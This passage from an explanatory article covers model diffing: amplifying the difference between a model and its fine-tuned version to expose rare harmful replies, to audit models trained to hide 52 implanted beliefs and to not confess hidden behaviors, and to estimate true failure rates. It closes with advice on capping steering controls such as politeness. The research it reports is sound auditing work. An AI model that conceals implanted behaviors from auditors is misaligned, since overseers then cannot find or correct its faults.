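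In one test, Goodfire's researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model then gave a harmful reply to an unrelated question about marriage once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30 attempts, and the replies were still coherent.

The method can also reveal a problem long before training ends. After the first 5% of a training run, another model refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. When the difference training had made was exaggerated, it complied once in 25 attempts. The fully trained model complied once in 100.

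The right strength depends on how much the model has changed. The researchers used α = 20 in the second test because the model had changed so little. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text may break down before a fault is exaggerated enough to notice. It also cites Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a section on the technique.

Their own method avoids the problem by generating no text. It runs both models on ordinary passages and lists the tokens whose scores training raised most often. They tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs and to hide them. One belief was that AI systems that grade recipes prefer ones with chocolate. The list included "chocolate", along with words related to at least a third of the beliefs. An auditor can use such a list to decide where to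 look, but can't learn from it what the model does.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports tests on 56 models, all trained not to confess, with 14 kinds of implanted behavior. Exaggerating the difference between each model and a reference model helped expose the behaviors. This also worked when the original model was unavailable and a model with a safety prompt was the reference.

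### From an exaggerated rate to the real one

An exaggerated model shows that a fault exists, but its failure rate of 1 in 30 is not the real rate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) work out how to recover the real rate.

Training meant to remove a fault can be reversed. In the main example, a model learns to compare secret codes in a way that always takes the same time. The fault is an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The trained model is at α = −1 and the model before training is at α = 0. Positive values go past the untrained model, where the fault becomes common. At α = 4.5, it appeared in 124 of 1,024 replies, or 12%.

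Below the level where the rate starts to saturate, the logarithm of the rate P follows roughly a straight line:

log P(α) = log P(4.5) + s · (α − 4.5)

The slope s can be calculated without a second measurement. The models' token probabilities give the rate at which each faulty reply becomes more likely as α rises, and s is the average of these rates.

Suppose the slope s is 1.5, an invented value. The trained model is 5.5 units away, so its estimated rate is 0.12 · e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. Small errors in the slope matter a lot over this distance. If the true slope were 1.6, this estimate would be too high by a factor of 1.7.

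Saturation also affects this estimate, because the curve flattens near the top. A slope measured there is too small, which makes the estimate too high. Reichherzer and colleagues look for a better place to measure by tracking how far the outputs have moved from the untrained model's, which doesn't require anyone to label faults. If more than half of the replies at the chosen strength still have the fault, the method gives no estimate.

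They compared 41 estimates with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of replies. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the counted rate, for rates down to a few in 100,000. Two of the four misses came from longer pieces of code, where one estimate was about an eighth of the counted rate and the other was five times too high.

Researchers could check this extrapolation, and it mostly worked. But the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and short pieces of code, and the method needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model. Exaggeration also creates a less safe model. Reichherzer and colleagues note that anyone who can do this already has the less safe of the two versions, though the exaggerated model can be worse than either.

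### What a control needs before release

The maker of a control should measure the requested behavior, the output quality and the most relevant related behaviors at every setting. For politeness, the results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Setting | Politeness, 0–100 | Correct closing time | Mistaken visitors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 97% | 92% |
| 4 | 68 | 97% | 91% |
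| 5 | 80 | 97% | 88% |
| 6 | 86 | 96% | 74% |
| 7 | 87 | 90% | 60% |
| 8 | 87 | 71% | 41% |

The library would probably stop at 6 if it considered only politeness and closing times, but the last column is a good reason to stop at 5. A text control needs a separate limit for each behavior that matters, unlike Ezra and colleagues' image sliders, which ended at a single combined limit.

Nobody can test every related behavior, but the studies suggest where to begin. Goyal and Daumé's steered models failed on disguised requests, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models failed with sad or mistaken users. In both cases, tests of general knowledge usually showed little change. Ordinary samples are too small to reveal very rare faults, so exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model may be the only practical check.

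The cap should be set some margin below the point where any important curve starts to fall, because that point varies between prompts. Where possible, the cap should apply to the combined effect of all settings and instructions. The maker should also confirm it on questions not used to choose it, and measure again whenever the underlying model changes.

Whoever publishes the control's range should also state what the tests covered. If the staff read "Tested from 1 to 5 on 2,000 English questions about opening hours and loans", they can see that nobody has tested the control on questions about medicines.

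If a user asks for more than the cap, the control should immediately show a notice that the request is above it. Basing the notice on the measured curves is safer than having a scorer rate each reply, because the scorer may also stop working outside its training range. For politeness, a short note that 5 is the highest level is enough. For caution, the notice should also state that higher settings give no further protection and that a librarian should check any answer about medicines.
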